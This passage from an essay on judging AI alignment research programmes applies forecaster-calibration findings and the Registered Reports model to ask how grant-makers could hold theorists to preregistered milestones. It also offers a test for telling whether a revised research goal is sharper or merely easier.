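Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far their own earlier probabilities implied they should. Experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") moved about 59 percent of the way, and those devoted to one big idea ("hedgehogs") moved 19 percent. For example, if a failed prediction should lower an expert's confidence in a theory from 70 percent to 40 percent, a typical fox would drop to about 52 percent and a typical hedgehog to about 64 percent.

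Anyone who spends ten years on one theory of agents is at some risk of relying on it too heavily. To measure this, readers would need to know how likely the researcher thought a particular failure was if the theory was right, and how likely if it was wrong. They could then work out how much confidence the researcher ought to lose after a missed milestone. The six programmes' forecasts don't include these figures.

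### Settling the test before the results

Psychologists have tried a stricter remedy for flattering results. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary studies but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

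They thought the gap plausibly arose because Registered Reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But it would be surprising if psychologists' hypotheses were really correct 96 percent of the time.

*Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons, which combined Registered Reports with studies whose authors had only written down their plans in advance. The gaps were smaller, at 48 against 66 percent and 64 against 79 percent. The samples differ, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a written plan works better when somebody else enforces it. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that a Registered Report's plan can be changed only in minor ways, and only with the editor's approval.

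Most of the alignment programmes publish their criteria early, but this is a weak commitment because they can change the criteria without asking anyone. ARIA, for example, holds its research teams to agreed objectives, but it was free to cancel the programme stages those objectives served.

A grant-maker could act as the editor. Before the work began, it would agree with the researcher on a milestone and on what they would both conclude if it was missed, and an outsider would have to approve any change. The grant-maker would promise not to cut the funding just because the result was negative, as a journal promises to publish negative results. Theorists can't describe their methods in advance the way psychologists can, since finding the method is often the whole job, but they can say what it would mean if they hadn't found one by a certain date.

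### Sharper or just easier

Researchers who change a criterion often say they have learned what the right question is. Sometimes this is true, and holding them to the old question would be silly. ARC, for example, says its sampling test led it to better algorithms.

To tell whether a new goal is sharper or merely lower, readers can think of several possible results and judge each one by both the old wording and the new:

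- The goal is **sharper** if the new wording settles cases that the old one left open, and the two agree on all the others.
- It is **lower** if some result would fail the old wording but pass the new one.
- It is **higher** if some result would pass the old wording but fail the new one.

By this test, Marta would sharpen her criterion by promising to give up her definition if it failed on most of the ten networks. If she counted only the networks her definition applies to, she would lower it, because she could name the goals of two, exclude the other eight and claim success.

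A single change can make a goal both more precise and less demanding. ARC's sampling test is more precise than its 2022 aim of finding explanations, which didn't define a good explanation. But the test is less demanding than ELK, because an algorithm could match sampling without getting a single honest answer from a model. ARIA made its goal for applications less demanding, since a verified firewall could satisfy its 2026 thesis but not its 2024 one. Turner narrowed his essay on reward to one family of algorithms, so a planning agent that sought reward would be evidence against the original essay but not the current version. Kosoy's requirements mostly became more precise or more demanding.

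Lowering a goal can be sensible if reaching the lower one would still be useful. The author should then say plainly that the goal is lower, grade the work against the old goal, and argue that the new one is enough. ARC has done the first and third, admitting that matching sampling is easier than full understanding and listing what else its plan would need. MIRI graded its 2017 research as a failure three years before it adopted its new priorities, so readers had little reason to take those priorities as a sign that the old research had worked.
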